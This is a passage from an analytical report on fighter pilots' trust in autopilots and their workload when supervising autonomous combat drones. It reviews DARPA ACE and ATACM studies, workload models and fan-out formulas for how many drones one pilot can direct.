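The researchers left the larger problem of sorting the trust they had measured into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust for future work. Eye tracking alone can't do this, because a low cross-check ratio is sensible with an excellent autopilot and reckless with a poor one. Researchers also have to measure the autopilot's performance. SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's trust research, had reached a similar point a year earlier, having measured and modeled pilots' trust. Halldale's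 *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) described the next step as comparing that trust with what the autonomy could do.

### When trust is too high or too low

In the SoarTech presentation *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) borrows a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities: the chance that the person would succeed at the task by hand (P_man), the chance that the machine would succeed (P_auto), and the person's estimate of the machine's chance (P_trust).

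- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto

In the first case the pilot wrongly thinks the autopilot is the better flier, and in the second the pilot wrongly thinks he or she is. An example with invented numbers shows how this works in a dogfight.

| Pilot's chance of winning by hand | Autopilot's real chance | Pilot's estimate of the autopilot's chance | Verdict |
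|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 80% | Over-trust |
| 60% | 80% | 50% | Under-trust |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | Neither |

The pilot in the bottom row badly underestimates the autopilot but still leaves it on, which is the right decision, so under the definition the pilot has made no error. That seems fair for choosing who should fly, but it ignores how often the pilot checks the autopilot, which matters a great deal for workload. Someone who thinks the autopilot has a 60 percent chance will probably check it far more often than someone who knows the figure is 90 percent, and so get much less battle management done, even though both leave it on. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* describes how over-trust leads people to neglect a system for too long, while under-trust makes them supervise it at the expense of their other tasks.

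The definition also assumes that the better flier should fly. A battle manager has something else to do, and taking the controls means putting it down. If the autopilot has a 60 percent chance in the dogfight and the pilot 70, it could still be right to leave the autopilot on, provided that the pilot's attention is worth more to the rest of the formation than ten points in this one fight. (It is the pilot's own neck, so many might disagree.)

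All of this requires a figure for P_auto, which is hard to get. Javorsek compared ACE with self-driving car programs, which put a human behind the wheel and count the miles between disengagements. According to an estimate on his slides, it takes 275 million miles to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The Air Force had one suitable aircraft and very few flight hours. Javorsek wanted to use whole squadrons of crewed aircraft as test vehicles and measure the hours per disengagement. Until somebody collects data on something like that scale, pilots will be matching their trust to a reliability that nobody knows well.

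### The attention budget

A pilot cannot watch the battle while checking the autopilot. Suppose, for illustration, that each check takes two seconds, including the time to find one's place on the display again. A pilot who checks every ten seconds spends 20 percent of the fight checking and leaves the autopilot unwatched for eight seconds at a time, long enough for a jet at 450 knots to fly a nautical mile. Checking every five seconds shortens the gap to three seconds but takes 40 percent of the pilot's time.

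Checking more often therefore quickly takes up much more of the pilot's attention, and it still doesn't protect against the fastest failures. Near the ground, three seconds may be too long. For failures of this kind, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and fighters already have one for avoiding the ground. Javorsek's timeline of aviation autonomy dates the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, to 2014. A pilot who can count on it has one less reason to look up. Much of the relief in a self-flying fighter may come from safeguards like this, which make some checks unnecessary, as well as from the skill of the dogfighting software.

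The sum above is too pessimistic in one respect, because a look outside to check the autopilot may also show the pilot where the enemy is. The pilot can also do some of the monitoring without looking, by feeling a turn tighten and hearing the engine. According to Wickens's theory of separate mental resources, these sensations should interfere less with reading a display than another display would.

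It is too optimistic in another, because it treats every second of the fight as equally valuable. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis from the same Iowa group, Thompson (2022) set out to identify which phases of air combat raise or lower the workload of a person whose aircraft an AI is flying. The possible factors included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of tasks the pilot had, and the information on display. The thesis's public abstract does not rank them. A cockpit designer can change the tasks and the displays but cannot control how close the enemy gets. If distance and position matter most, workload will peak when the enemy is near, whatever the cockpit's design, and the pilot will have free attention mainly in the calmer parts of the fight.

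Some automation avoids the problem by doing less. Javorsek's slides describe Death Claw, which took over the last part of aiming the gun, a difficult task that requires a lot of attention. In flight tests in November 2017, performance improved substantially and all the pilots' comments were positive. A pilot using it is presumably still watching the target, so there is no second task to neglect, but the pilot also isn't free to manage a battle.

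### Making the checks cheaper

If checking the autopilot takes up the pilot's attention, a system that helps pilots check at the right moments should free some of that attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested this idea in an experiment that ACE partly funded. Participants flew in live combat maneuvers with autonomous agents simulated to be in control of the aircraft, and worked on non-flying tasks that arose from the combat scenario, with and without an "attention calibration system". The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, overall task performance and trust went up and cognitive workload went down.

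This is the most encouraging result in the ACE research for the view that autonomy relieves pilots, because performance improved without extra effort. The published abstract reports the direction of these changes but not their size, the number of participants, or how the system works, so a reader can't tell from it whether the gain would matter in combat.

The comparison was also between an autopilot with the aid and an autopilot without it. It therefore shows that monitoring can take less effort, but not that a pilot whose jet flies itself has less to do than one who flies by hand. The result also gives some support to the skeptics. If an aid can lower the workload, then pilots without it were spending effort they could have saved, most likely on monitoring.

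The rise in trust is harder to interpret. More trust is good if the pilots had been checking a sound autopilot too often, and bad if the system made them complacent. The better scores suggest that they had been checking too often, but a pilot who stops checking altogether will also do better on the other task until something goes wrong. It is therefore important to test whether pilots with the aid still notice the autopilot's mistakes.

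SoarTech had earlier tried a different approach to the same problem. Taylor describes a virtual-reality cockpit that showed three cues in the pilot's headset. The first was the autopilot's assessment of whether the jet was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and how that was changing. The second was its estimate, as a percentage, of the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and force of coming turns, so that they would not surprise a pilot who had a hand on the display.

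Pilots found the first cue useful, although some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The estimate of winning was hard to compute and useful only if it was reliable. The turn warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it, and the developers expected it to be more valuable in real flight, where pilots feel the force of a turn. The developers also found that the software revised its assessments several times a second, so they had to slow the display to a speed that people could follow. This is another example of Bainbridge's point about computers and human pace, though slowing a display does much less harm than slowing the autopilot. Taylor adds that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less. Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*,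 adjust the machine instead, making its safety margins depend on the operator's measured attention.

### From the pilot's own jet to the drones

These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing DARPA's claim about battle management in real flight, but in most of them the pilot supervises a single aircraft from inside it. The first pilots to direct CCAs will instead fly their own F-22s while the software flies a separate, uncrewed jet.

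A pilot whose life depends on the autopilot will probably check it more often than one who risks losing only an uncrewed aircraft, so the L-29 flights may overstate how much attention each drone would take. On the other hand, a pilot supervising a drone can't feel its movements through the seat. All the information about what it is doing has to come from displays or the radio, where it competes with everything else for the pilot's attention. The pilot also can't disengage a drone's autopilot and simply fly the aircraft. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger, and the ACE flights can't settle the question.

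In a dogfight, the pilot looks out of the window to check the autopilot and down at a display to manage the battle, so an eye tracker can tell the two tasks apart. Dogfights are rare, however. The Next Web reported in 2021 that only one had involved an American aircraft in the previous twenty years. In a fight beyond visual range, the drones and the battle may appear on the same screen. Checking the drones would then be easier, since the pilot would hardly have to look away, but the cross-check ratio would be much harder to measure.

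In the ACE experiments on trust, pilots did not command a formation while monitoring the autopilot. *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes a related project that combined the two jobs. In its L-29 set-up, an AI agent attacked and defended with the pilot's own jet while the pilot directed up to four simulated drones against cruise missiles. This is almost exactly the cockpit DARPA envisions. However, the project was intended to design displays for the instructors and commanders who watch such a mission, not to find out whether the arrangement relieves the pilot.

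The project's scoring did not settle whether less work is always better. Software classified the pilot's heart signal on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 meant too little work, 4 to 6 was ideal and 7 to 10 was too much. By that scale, an autopilot that lowered a pilot's workload from 5 to 2 would have done harm. But the project also calculated "workload efficiency" by adding 4 to the performance score and subtracting the workload, so a pilot at 2 would score higher than an equally successful pilot at 5.

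The Iowa laboratory has since taken part in flights in which the AI flies aircraft other than the supervisor's. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes tests in which a controller in an L-39 jet ordered two AI-enabled L-29s to engage simulated enemy fighters. The controller had to direct two aircraft and could not feel either of them turn.

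## Giving orders to three wingmen during an air battle

The controller in the L-39 directed two jets. An F-22 pilot may have more, and will have to direct them while fighting. The most detailed account of this task comes from Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM), a Pentagon research project. The Air Force had nine experienced former military pilots each fly four battles in a simulated cockpit after some practice.

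In every battle, the pilot's fighter and three drones faced four enemy aircraft. The pilot had ten minutes to destroy them before a bomber arrived, which any surviving enemy could attack. The battle ended early if all four enemy aircraft were destroyed, or if the pilot or all three drones were lost. *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) explains how the team used video of these battles to build the workload model in Andrews's thesis. The thesis gives the ratings and counts that went into the model.

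### One order from start to finish

To have a drone attack an enemy fighter, the pilot finds the target on a display, works out a plan for one, two or three drones, and checks their status to choose one that is free. ATACM's pilots gave orders by voice, so the pilot next presses a switch on the control stick, says the order, and presses again to confirm it. The pilot then watches the drone begin, decides whether to override it, and follows the attack. Finally, the pilot learns from the display or over the headset whether the target has been destroyed, and repeats the process if it hasn't.

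Saying the order is a small part of this, and most of the remaining work is looking and deciding.

The pilots gave 535 orders in 36 battles, or about 15 per battle. The battles lasted a little over eight and a half minutes on average, so an order went out roughly every 35 seconds. Nearly half were orders to attack, or about seven per battle against only four enemies. This is consistent with the drones' kill rate of about 55 percent when they met an enemy, at which a pilot would have to order an attack nearly twice for each kill.

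The pilots repeated about one order in eight. The drones refused only 12 orders, and the pilots considered overriding a drone 22 times and did so 15 times. Repeating orders therefore seems to have been a more common nuisance than refused orders or bad tactics by the drones, and each repeat meant more talking during a fight. Pilots would presumably override the drones more often if the software made more mistakes, or if the pilots had more time to look for them.

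### Steering, directing and delegating

ATACM's pilots could give three kinds of order. With vector steering, the pilot tells a drone which way to turn or how fast to fly, and the drone does exactly that. In a pilot-directed engagement, the pilot names a formation or a target to intercept, and the drones work out how to get there. With the third kind, named after the Tactical Battle Manager software behind it, the pilot names a target to attack, and the drone chooses and carries out its own tactics unless the pilot vetoes them.

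| Kind of order | Example | Time to give | Load while giving it | Load while watching the drone | Average drones lost, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector steering | "Turn left 45 degrees" | 40 seconds | 11.6 | 11.8 | 0.14 |
| Pilot-directed engagement | Form up and intercept target 1 | 10 seconds | 11.3 | 11.2 | 0.12 |
| Tactical Battle Manager | Attack target 1 | 5 seconds | 10.9 | 10.8 | 0.08 |

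Each time is how long it takes to get a drone to do the same job, so the 40 seconds for steering covers a series of turns and speeds. The load figures come from Andrews's model, and a higher figure means harder work.

The two load columns help to explain why delegating barely lowered the modeled pilot's average workload. Giving an order and watching a drone carry it out have almost the same rating, so a pilot who finishes speaking sooner just starts watching sooner and stays about as busy. Fewer enemies survived when the pilot delegated, so the time saved probably went into getting more drones into the fight sooner. Average workload does not measure that substantial benefit.

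The main drawback of delegating is that the pilot knows less about what the drone will do next. Andrews recommended building drones that accept all three kinds of order so that pilots would have enough control to anticipate the drones' behavior, even though attack orders alone resulted in the most enemy kills. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't come from the model's results. The model doesn't penalize the pilot for failing to anticipate a drone, so it could not have shown the benefit of anticipating one.

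The real pilots also used all three kinds of orders. About 47 percent were orders to attack, 19 percent were of the middle kind and 35 percent were steering. The steering figure somewhat overstates how often pilots preferred to steer, because one maneuver can take several steering orders. Still, they steered drones by voice even though the software could handle the tactics.

*A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat* (2017) describes the Tactical Battle Manager, software that chooses goals, plans how to reach them, tries to recognize what the opponent is doing, predicts what will happen next, and detects when events depart from the prediction. In simulated battles it significantly outperformed software that followed an expert's script. Because it can detect when its own plan is failing, a busy pilot could have less to check. According to the Naval Research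 Laboratory, whose researchers worked on the software, expert pilots in early trials were positive about trusting it with a drone under their command.

### How the model adds up workload

The model rates each task up to 7 on each of several channels, including vision, hearing, touch, thought, movement and speech. An order to attack scores 4.3 for hearing, 4.6 for thought and 2.0 for speech, for a total of 10.9. When the pilot does several tasks at once, the model adds their scores.

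Andrews and colleagues report that the pilot's workload peaked at 61 in one run, while the pilot was scanning the surroundings, checking whether a drone had hit its target, steering the fighter and listening to the radio. The thesis's ratings for those tasks add up to almost exactly 61.

| What the pilot is doing | Ratings | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the surroundings | Thought 6.8, vision 4.4 | 11.2 |
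| Checking the drone's target on the display | Thought 4.6, vision 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Checking the drone's target over the headset | Hearing 3.0, thought 4.6, speech 2.0 | 9.6 |
| Following the display to steer the fighter | Thought 6.8, vision 4.4 | 11.2 |
| Moving the stick to steer the fighter | Thought 6.8, fine movement 2.6, touch 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Taking a radio call | Hearing 3.0, thought 4.6, speech 2.0 | 9.6 |
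| Total | | 60.6 |

Thought accounts for 34.2 points, more than half of the total, and some of it appears to be counted twice. Steering the fighter scores 6.8 for thought at the display and another 6.8 at the stick, although the pilot is presumably thinking about one turn. Checking the target also counts thought twice. If the model counted thought only once per job, the peak would fall to 49.2, well below its overload threshold of 60. The lone pilot's score would fall too, so the correction affects the claim of overload more than the comparison between the two arrangements.

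### More kills, more work and badly timed radio calls

Directing drones raised the modeled pilot's average workload from 33.8 to 42.3, or about 25 percent, and the peak in the plotted runs from 47 to 61. But an average of only 1.58 of the four enemies survived against the pilot with drones, compared with 3.78 against the lone pilot. The pilot with drones destroyed all four in 18.4 percent of runs, and the lone pilot never did.

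In the model, the pilot has a quarter more work, and there are about eleven times as many kills. An air force might gladly accept that trade-off if the pilot can cope with the busiest moments.

While the pilot with drones was steering the fighter and supervising, the load stayed between 40 and 42. It passed 60 twice, both times after a radio call. Without the call, the sum in the table would be 51. The lone pilot's load also peaked when a call coincided with an attack, and the call had the same rating. The drones left the pilot with less spare capacity for the radio but did not make it harder to deal with.

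Delegating did little to lower peak workload. When the modeled pilot used only one kind of order, the maximum was between 56 and 57 for every kind, compared with 46 for the lone pilot. The single-order maximums were all just under 60, so the run that reached 61 may have been a bad one.

However, the model probably understates the trouble that radio calls cause. The pilot uses the same voice and ears for the drones and the radio, and Wickens's theory predicts that such tasks will interfere with each other. Andrews's scores appear to be plain sums, which treat talking while listening as no worse than looking while listening. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) added a penalty for conflicting tasks in its model of pilots flying Predator drones from the ground. In one example, a voice call worth 4 points arrived during a course update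 worth 12, and the conflict between them added 7.3, for a total load of 23.3. In that model too, voice and text messages caused most of the short spikes in workload.

Andrews and colleagues judged the workload manageable as long as the pilot had no emergency and no long conversation with anyone outside the team. They also expected real missions to involve more radio traffic than their model did. Those conditions would be hard to meet in an air battle, where other pilots and controllers will want to talk when the fighting is most intense.

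### How much the model assumes

The model represents the pilot's work as four parallel loops of tasks, which cover basic flying, directing the drones, fighting with the pilot's own aircraft, and using the radio. This structure almost guarantees that adding a loop adds workload, so the model could hardly have shown that drones reduce a fighting pilot's workload.

The size of the averages follows closely from the ratings. Steering the fighter toward a target scores 22.6 and scanning the surroundings scores 11.2, which add up to the lone pilot's average of 33.8. Directing the drones adds 8.5, somewhat less than the score for a single attack order.

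The pilot who stayed out of the fight had an average workload score about 22.6 points lower. That difference matches the score for steering the fighter toward a target, but a pilot who hangs back still has to steer the jet, which suggests that much of the apparent relief is an artifact of the scoring.

Mitchell and Samms explain in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling* that overloaded people stop a task, ignore a new one or do the tasks in turn, and that any of these can harm performance. A real pilot whose workload was about to exceed 60 might stop watching a drone for ten seconds and perhaps notice a threat too late.

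The overload threshold of 60 is also a convention. Mitchell and Samms, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, report that researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Modelers had used 60, 40 and even 7 in earlier projects, and the laboratory found a single value hard to defend. Andrews's pilot with drones is overloaded on average if the threshold is 40, but only for moments if it is 60.

Andrews cites McGrogan and Schneider's thesis as one source for the figure of 60. They ran their model through a demanding twelve-hour Predator mission, found that the load stayed below 58.3 90 percent of the time, and rounded up. But their scores include penalties for conflict, and Andrews's apparently do not. A pilot can therefore take on more work before reaching 60 on Andrews's scale, so it is less reassuring that the load was mostly below that level.

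Mitchell and Samms prefer to compare the workload of a new design with that of the existing one in each phase of a mission. If the new design raises the workload, they ask whether better performance makes up for it. By that standard, drones increase the pilot's workload in the attack phase, but there is a strong case that the result is worth it. Andrews and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, which doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for overload.

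The model's estimate of how much the drones helped depends on a fair comparison with a lone pilot, but nobody in the ATACM study flew without drones. Andrews simulated the lone pilot by deleting the drones from the model while keeping the data on how pilots with drones had fought. When those pilots met an enemy themselves, they killed it only 11 percent of the time and died 24 percent of the time. They were new to the simulator and had three drones to think about. A pilot with no drones to direct might well fight better, in which case the estimate is too high. The comparison also pits one fighter against four, a battle few commanders would choose.

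Andrews checked the model against the human battles, and it matched them fairly well on how many aircraft survived and how long the fighting lasted. This was a modest test, because the model's timings and probabilities came from the same battles. It also did not test the workload scores. The pilots filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but they had all flown with drones, so Andrews had no answers from pilots flying without them for comparison.

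The model also leaves out the routine scans of instruments and airspace that pilots make to maintain situation awareness, and the strain of hard turns. Andrews and colleagues thought that including these would have raised the workload further. The same omissions would lower the lone pilot's total too, so it is unclear how much including these burdens would change the gap between the two totals.

For these reasons, the 25 percent figure deserves little weight as a measurement. The finding about radio calls is more useful because it identifies a specific combination of tasks that researchers can test with real pilots.

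### Pilots with and without drones

An earlier experiment did compare flying with and without drones to supervise. In *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) had 34 military fighter aviators fly close formation in F-18 simulators for three five-minute sessions. In the first session, they only had to hold formation. In the other two, flown in random order, they also had a second task, which was to find a ground target with a camera pod in one session and to supervise a team of drones in the other.

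The drone task used a tablet fixed to the left side of the cockpit. The aviator sent two scout drones to four sites, looked through their pictures for missile launchers, and then sent armed drones to attack. The first two armed drones always got shot down, so the aviator had to notice the loss and try again. The cycle of finding, ordering, watching and assessing is much the same as in ATACM, except that the aviator uses touch instead of speech.

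Both extra tasks made the aviators fly farther from the lead aircraft and hold their distance less steadily. The drone task was significantly harder than the pod task. McMullen and Grass smoothed some noisy distance readings from the simulators, but the effect was also significant in the raw data. Practice is unlikely to explain the effect, because the session without an extra task came first and practice would have helped in the later sessions.

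The experiment is good evidence that supervising drones takes attention away from flying, but weaker evidence that drones are harder to manage than other equipment. The aviators had trained extensively with the pod, but had learned the drone controls only in a briefing and a practice run. With more training, they might have found the drones no harder to manage than the pod. However, McMullen and Grass found no evidence that aviators with more flight hours coped better with the drone task.

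Close formation is also an unusually hard test, because a wingman has to make small corrections constantly and even a glance at a tablet interferes with them. A pilot directing CCAs from farther back could look away more freely. But the computer-controlled lead aircraft did all the air-to-air fighting in this experiment, whereas a pilot with CCAs may have to fight as well.

Later work has asked somewhat different questions. *Reshaping Airpower* added the comparison of results that McMullen and Grass lacked, but only in a model. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* had pilots control increasing numbers of drones and measured how quickly their gaze responded to questions about where the drones were. This tested the effect of adding drones to a team, but not whether a pilot is better off with a team at all.

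Flight tests could eventually provide the comparison. European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) describes a test that used a satellite datalink to connect an F-35 with an MQ-20 drone standing in for a CCA. To learn whether such a drone relieves the pilot, researchers would need the same pilots to fly the same mission with the drone, without it, and with a human wingman instead. The flights would also need to include ordinary radio traffic, because it pushed the modeled pilot over the limit.

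## How many wingmen one pilot can supervise

The experimenters gave each pilot in the Air Force's simulator three drones and tested no other number, so those battles can't show whether three was too many or too few. Robotics researchers have had a way to estimate the right number since 2003. It is crude, but it shows what that number depends on.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time (NT) as how long an operator can ignore a robot after giving it an instruction before its performance falls below the minimum the operator will accept. This happens when the robot finishes its task, gets stuck or goes astray. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

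Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts IT + NT, and it needs the operator for IT of that. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is:

IT / (IT + NT)

Fan-out is the number of robots that would take up all of the operator's time, which is the inverse of that share:

Fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

NT / IT is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 is the first robot.

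If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1, or five drones.

But supervising five drones would take all of the operator's time. Each drone in this example takes 20 percent, so an operator with three drones would have 40 percent left over, a share Olsen and Goodrich call "free time". Fan-out is the number of drones that leaves no free time, so an air force that wants its pilots to have spare capacity for managing the battle should plan for fewer drones than the formula gives.

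Interaction time is hard to measure because most of the effort is thinking. An observer can time how long a pilot talks or presses buttons, but can't tell whether a pilot looking at a display is thinking about a drone. In the simulated battles behind Andrews's model, each drone got a new order about every 105 seconds, and an order to attack took 5 seconds to give. If speaking were the only interaction, one pilot could direct 21 drones. The number would be much lower if it included the time spent choosing a drone and watching it.

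### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that estimates also have to include the time drones spend waiting, which could itself cause the system to fail. A drone may wait while the operator works out what to do about it, while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed that anything has changed. A simple way to allow for waiting time (WT) is to add it to the interaction time:

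Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the example, 15 seconds of waiting cuts the number of drones one pilot can supervise from five to three, since 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

Better automation does not remove all of this waiting. Cummings and Mitchell studied a highly automated system that operators managed by exception, stepping in only when needed, which should have removed most of the waiting for decisions and for other vehicles. But waiting caused by gaps in the operators' situation awareness still reduced their estimated capacity by 36 percent, enough to lower a capacity of five drones to about three.

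*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots people can handle. Its explanation is that neglect time combines how long the robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. If a pilot believes that a drone can go only 30 seconds without attention when it can really go 60, that mistake would cut the number of drones in the example from five to three, even without any waiting.

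The right number of wingmen depends partly on how closely a pilot's trust in them matches their reliability. Two pilots with identical wingmen may therefore be able to supervise different numbers, and a squadron might reasonably start new pilots with fewer.

### What a fight does to the number

Olsen and Goodrich cite driving a car as a task with almost no neglect time, meaning it takes nearly all of a person's attention. Hand-flying a fighter through hard maneuvers must be at least as demanding. Taken literally, the formula would leave a pilot in a dogfight no time for drones. In calmer phases, flying, fighting and talking on the radio might take half of the pilot's time, leaving enough to supervise half as many drones.

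Combat also shortens neglect time. According to Olsen and Goodrich, a neglected robot's performance declines faster when its task is more complex, for example because other vehicles are moving around it. In combat, an enemy pilot is also trying to make the drone's current orders useless.

The table applies these effects one after another to the same invented drone.

| What changes | Neglect time | Interaction plus waiting | Pilot's time available | Drones |
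|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | All | 5 |
| Drones have to wait | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | All | 3 |
| Pilot also flies and fights | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | Half | 1.5 |
| Combat halves the neglect time | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Half | 1 |
| Drones take orders in pairs | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Half | 2 |

Real CCAs may be able to go much longer without attention, which would raise every number in the last column but not change the direction of the effects.

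Averages also don't show how often several drones need the pilot at once. At the starting point in the table, each of the five drones needs attention a fifth of the time. If those needs arose independently, two or more drones would need the pilot at once about 26 percent of the time. With three drones, the figure would be about 10 percent. In battle the needs are not independent, because one enemy maneuver can upset the plans of the whole formation. If all five drones needed 15 seconds of attention at the same moment, the last would wait a minute for its turn.

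A pilot can supervise more drones if the drones cooperate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but that giving one command to several robots spreads the interaction time across them. This is why pairing the drones doubles the number in the last row of the table. Some of the software for this cooperation already exists. In the Skunk Works test that The War Zone described, the two AI-flown L-29s worked together once the controller had assigned their targets. The formation flight that Stassis reported in November 2026 was a step toward such cooperation with actual CCAs.

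The table probably overstates the benefit of cooperation, though. A pair takes no more supervision than a single drone only while the pilot does not need to know which aircraft is doing what. When a joint plan goes wrong, the pilot may have to work out what each drone was doing, which could easily take longer than correcting one drone.

### Seventy-six delivery drones

Delivery companies already have one person supervise far more aircraft than anybody proposes for a fighter pilot. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six professional drone pilots from the delivery company Wing, using Wing's displays and a simulation of deliveries around Dallas. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions, with about 30 drones in the air at a time in the first and an average of 76 in the second.

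The researchers estimated workload from the pilots' heartbeat, breathing, eyes, voices and muscles, on a scale of 0 to 100 where overload starts at 60. The average was about 29 in both sessions. In the session with more drones, the pilots rated their own workload slightly lower and answered 96 percent of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 93 percent in the first session.

Adams and colleagues believe that these results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones makes pilots perform worse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six people, all of whom supervised the larger fleet second. Many of them said the start of a session, especially the first, felt harder because they did not know what to expect. Practice could have hidden some of the effect of the extra drones.

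Still, the drones needed almost no attention from the pilots. If each had needed it regularly, adding 46 of them would surely have made a visible difference. Wing's software assigned and flew the deliveries. The pilots could do little except pause the whole system or order drones to land, and the experimenters left the landing order out of the study. About half of the pilots' glances went to a display of crewed air traffic and only a fifth to the display of Wing's drones. In the formula's terms, interaction time per drone was close to zero. The pilots were in effect supervising one delivery system, and the number of drones in it made little difference to them.

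Adams and colleagues also modeled workload in IMPRINT, the program Andrews used, and adjusted it so that each additional drone added less work than the one before. The model still predicted average workloads of 78 with the smaller fleet and 92 with the larger one, both well into overload. The model and the sensors do not measure exactly the same thing, but the large gap between their results makes it harder to trust the absolute scores in Andrews's thesis.

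One result looks more like the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. Toward the end of each session the weather report worsened, and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries. In the first session, four of the six had not responded correctly about two minutes later, mostly, it seems, because they had not noticed the change. Adams and colleagues think that the briefings before the session contributed to this. A delivery company can probably tolerate a two-minute delay, but that is about a quarter of the length of the average air battle in the Air Force's simulator.

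Wing's pilots also had no aircraft of their own to fly and no enemy, and did not have to choose a target for each drone. The same university's work on firefighting suggests that the last difference can matter. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulation in which certified pilots supervised four uncrewed aircraft over a wildfire while following radio instructions, sending commands to individual aircraft and avoiding other traffic. They coped with four, but their performance deteriorated when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two intruders arrived at once from distant directions. The article gives no figures for the decline. Still, supervising four aircraft that needed orders seems to have caused difficulties that supervising 76 self-sufficient ones did not.

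Other recent work supports the view that the number of aircraft is a poor guide to workload. In *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) concluded that fleet size had a small effect and that other visual and mental demands on the pilots explained more of the changes in workload. DroneLife reported that a working group on multi-aircraft operations found in July 2025 that communication requirements affected workload more than the number of drones did. This is consistent with Andrews's model, in which radio calls overloaded the pilot.

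Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to affect performance, such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it. Its results do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

### Four CCAs, alike or different

Fan-out is calculated as if all the robots were the same. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator also has to remember what each robot can do and what state it is in, which uses up limited memory. This could matter for CCAs, because experienced operators in a 2023 war game preferred to mix cheap, expendable aircraft with more capable ones.

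The Air Force Research Laboratory tested mixed teams in a realistic simulator and reported preliminary results in 2025. Seven fighter pilots each flew two missions of 60 to 90 minutes, supervising four CCAs while flying their own fighter. They had to choose the most suitable CCA to attack each ground target, and get away before an enemy interceptor arrived. In one mission the CCAs were identical, with full fuel and every type of weapon. In the other they had limited fuel and specialized weapons, so the pilot had to keep track of what each one could do. The order of the missions varied between pilots.

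The pilots reported about the same mental workload whether or not the team was mixed. The estimated difference was 0.07, and the analysis gave a 95 percent probability that the true difference was between −0.09 and 0.21 (the credible interval). Because this range includes zero, the researchers found no clear effect.

Seven pilots is a very small sample, and the laboratory planned to continue until it had 16. To compensate, the researchers started their analysis from the ratings of 13 pilots in a 2024 experiment by Lyons and colleagues. This is a sensible way to use scarce volunteers, but it makes the answer depend partly on the earlier experiment. Because of a data entry error, the seven pilots also used a scale from 1 to 5 instead of the earlier 1 to 7, so the researchers had to stretch the new ratings to fit. A pilot who found the mixed team slightly harder may have given both missions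 the same rating on the shorter scale, and rescaling can't recover that difference.

The researchers also suggest that the team of identical CCAs may have become more like the mixed team during the mission, as its aircraft used up different amounts of fuel and weapons.

Every pilot had four CCAs in both missions. Because no pilot flew alone or with fewer CCAs, the study doesn't show whether four is a comfortable number or whether the CCAs added to the pilots' work at all. The results offer some reassurance to an air force that has already settled on four CCAs per pilot and wants to mix types.

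### Where three and eight come from

Proposed ratios range from three to eight CCAs per fighter. Trevithick links the lower figure to coverage of former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall and the higher one to coverage of Lockheed Martin's technology for the F-35, but mentions no workload experiment behind either. A ratio can also be based on how many aircraft a datalink can handle or an air force can afford. A pilot may be able to supervise only three drones even if the fighter can send orders to eight.

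As an illustration, if each drone needs 30 seconds of interaction and waiting, and the pilot can spare half of his or her time, each of three drones must be able to go two and a half minutes without attention. With eight drones, that rises to seven and a half minutes, which is most of an average battle in the Air Force's simulator. If the pilot gave the eight their orders in pairs, three and a half minutes would be enough. Having eight drones per pilot therefore makes most sense if the pilot commands a few groups that organize themselves.

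The experiments with pilots cover only the lower end of the range. Pilots directed three drones in the Air Force simulator study behind Andrews's model and four in the 2025 study. Neither study varied the number of drones to find the pilots' limit, and no published experiment appears to have had fighter pilots direct eight CCAs while flying their own aircraft.

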